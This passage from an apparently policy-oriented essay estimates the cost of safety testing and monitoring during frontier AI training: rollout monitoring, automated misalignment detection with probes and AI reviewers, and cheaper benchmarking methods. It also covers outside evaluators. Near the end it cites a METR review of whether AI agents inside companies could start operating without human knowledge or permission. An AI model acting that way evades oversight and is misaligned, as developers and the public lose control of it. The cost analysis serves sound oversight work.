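Suppose half of a run's computation goes into reinforcement learning, 60% of that half generates rollouts, and 80% of the rollouts involve tools and need monitoring. Monitoring then adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 4.8%, to the run's computation. In the $59 million example, that comes to $2.8 million, about 14 times the cost of six light rounds and less than a third of the cost of six full assessments in parallel. The share would be higher in a run with more reinforcement learning.

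The 20% is the cost of monitoring, not of checkpoint tests. Monitoring checks work the model is already doing, so its cost rises with the number of rollouts, not with n. A checkpoint test requires new work from the model, and the developer has to pay for both that work and checking it. The two costs overlap when evaluations use tools, because OpenAI requires monitoring for those too. An extra 20% would raise the running cost of the light round from about $16,000 to about $19,500.

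### How far automation can cut the bill

Kapoor and colleagues built software that cuts the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading attempts across hundreds of virtual machines. When a training run has to wait for results, saving this time matters far more than saving tokens.

Automated screening can also save most of the staff time spent reading rollout transcripts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. The first uses probes to inspect the model's internal activity, and the later ones use AI reviewers and investigators. If a person needed 20 minutes per rollout, reading 300,000 would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. If the automated layers sent only one rollout in 1,000 to people, the reading would take 100 hours. The saving is worthwhile only if the layers rarely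 discard a serious case.

People still have to find out why a score is low. Hugging Face reports that errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A tester who saw only the final score could mistake broken software for a lack of ability. This mistake is especially likely at a checkpoint, since the model may be new to the tools.

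Researchers have found ways to run fewer or shorter tests, but these can work badly for safety. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes one method that Hugging Face recommends, which is to keep only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. This cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks the models in nearly the same order. But it removes the tasks that no earlier model had solved, where a new dangerous ability would show most clearly. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts during an attempt whether the agent will succeed, so that testers can stop early. It substantially reduces token use while preserving overall success rates. But a predictor trained on older agents might miss an unexpected success after a poor start, so safety testers should let at least some apparently hopeless attempts continue.

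Falling AI prices should reduce the cost of analysis more than the cost of running the tests. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Buyers get this saving when they can switch to a cheaper model that performs equally well. Testers can switch the other models they use, such as those that grade answers or read transcripts, but not the frontier checkpoint they are testing.

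Testers also need harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Testers often pay skilled people to attempt a task to find out how hard it is. If three people each spent 27 hours on each of 50 tasks at $100 an hour, they would cost $405,000. The formula omits this cost because the developer pays it once and can reuse the tasks in every round. Frequent testing spreads the cost over more rounds, until the tasks leak into training data or the developer starts using them to guide repairs.

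### Smaller developers and outside testers

The same tests take up a much larger share of the budget for a smaller training run. Six light rounds cost 0.3% of the $59 million run but about 41% of a $500,000 one. Current laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting small runs. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $17 million, and reaching California's 10²⁶ costs about $174 million. Six light rounds would add 1.2% to the cost of the cheapest run that the EU covers. Six full assessments in parallel would add about 54%, so a rule that required them of every developer above the EU's threshold would be hard to defend.

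Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than money. Six full assessments take 120 person-weeks in the example, or about 14 people working full-time for the 60 days. A large laboratory might have them, but a start-up probably would not. Light tests take about five person-weeks in total. A rule could require light tests from every covered developer, and full assessments only when a result is worrying or a run is unusually large.

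According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers already use a compute cutoff to decide which of their models to assess, with exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. A regulator would need a similar exception, because a small specialised model could be dangerous in its field.

Compute thresholds do nothing to lower the cost of testing for outsiders. Hugging Face says academic groups, government institutes and journalists who try to test frontier agents are now limited by money more than by technical ability. It estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. If only developers can afford thorough tests, outsiders have no good way to check developers' results. Hugging Face recommends publishing full test records in a shared format so that several groups don't pay for the same test,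 although this would be unwise for tests that have to stay secret.

The best-known independent evaluators have more money than they used to. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Fully assessing twenty frontier models a year, six times each, would cost about $187 million at the example's prices, well beyond METR's means. But if developers supplied the computation, outsiders would pay only for the analysis, about $24 million.

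Outsiders could also assess companies instead of individual models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does this, examining whether AI agents inside the participating companies could have started operating without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. The work involved then doesn't grow with the number of models or checkpoints, but a model could pass through its most dangerous stage of training between two reviews.
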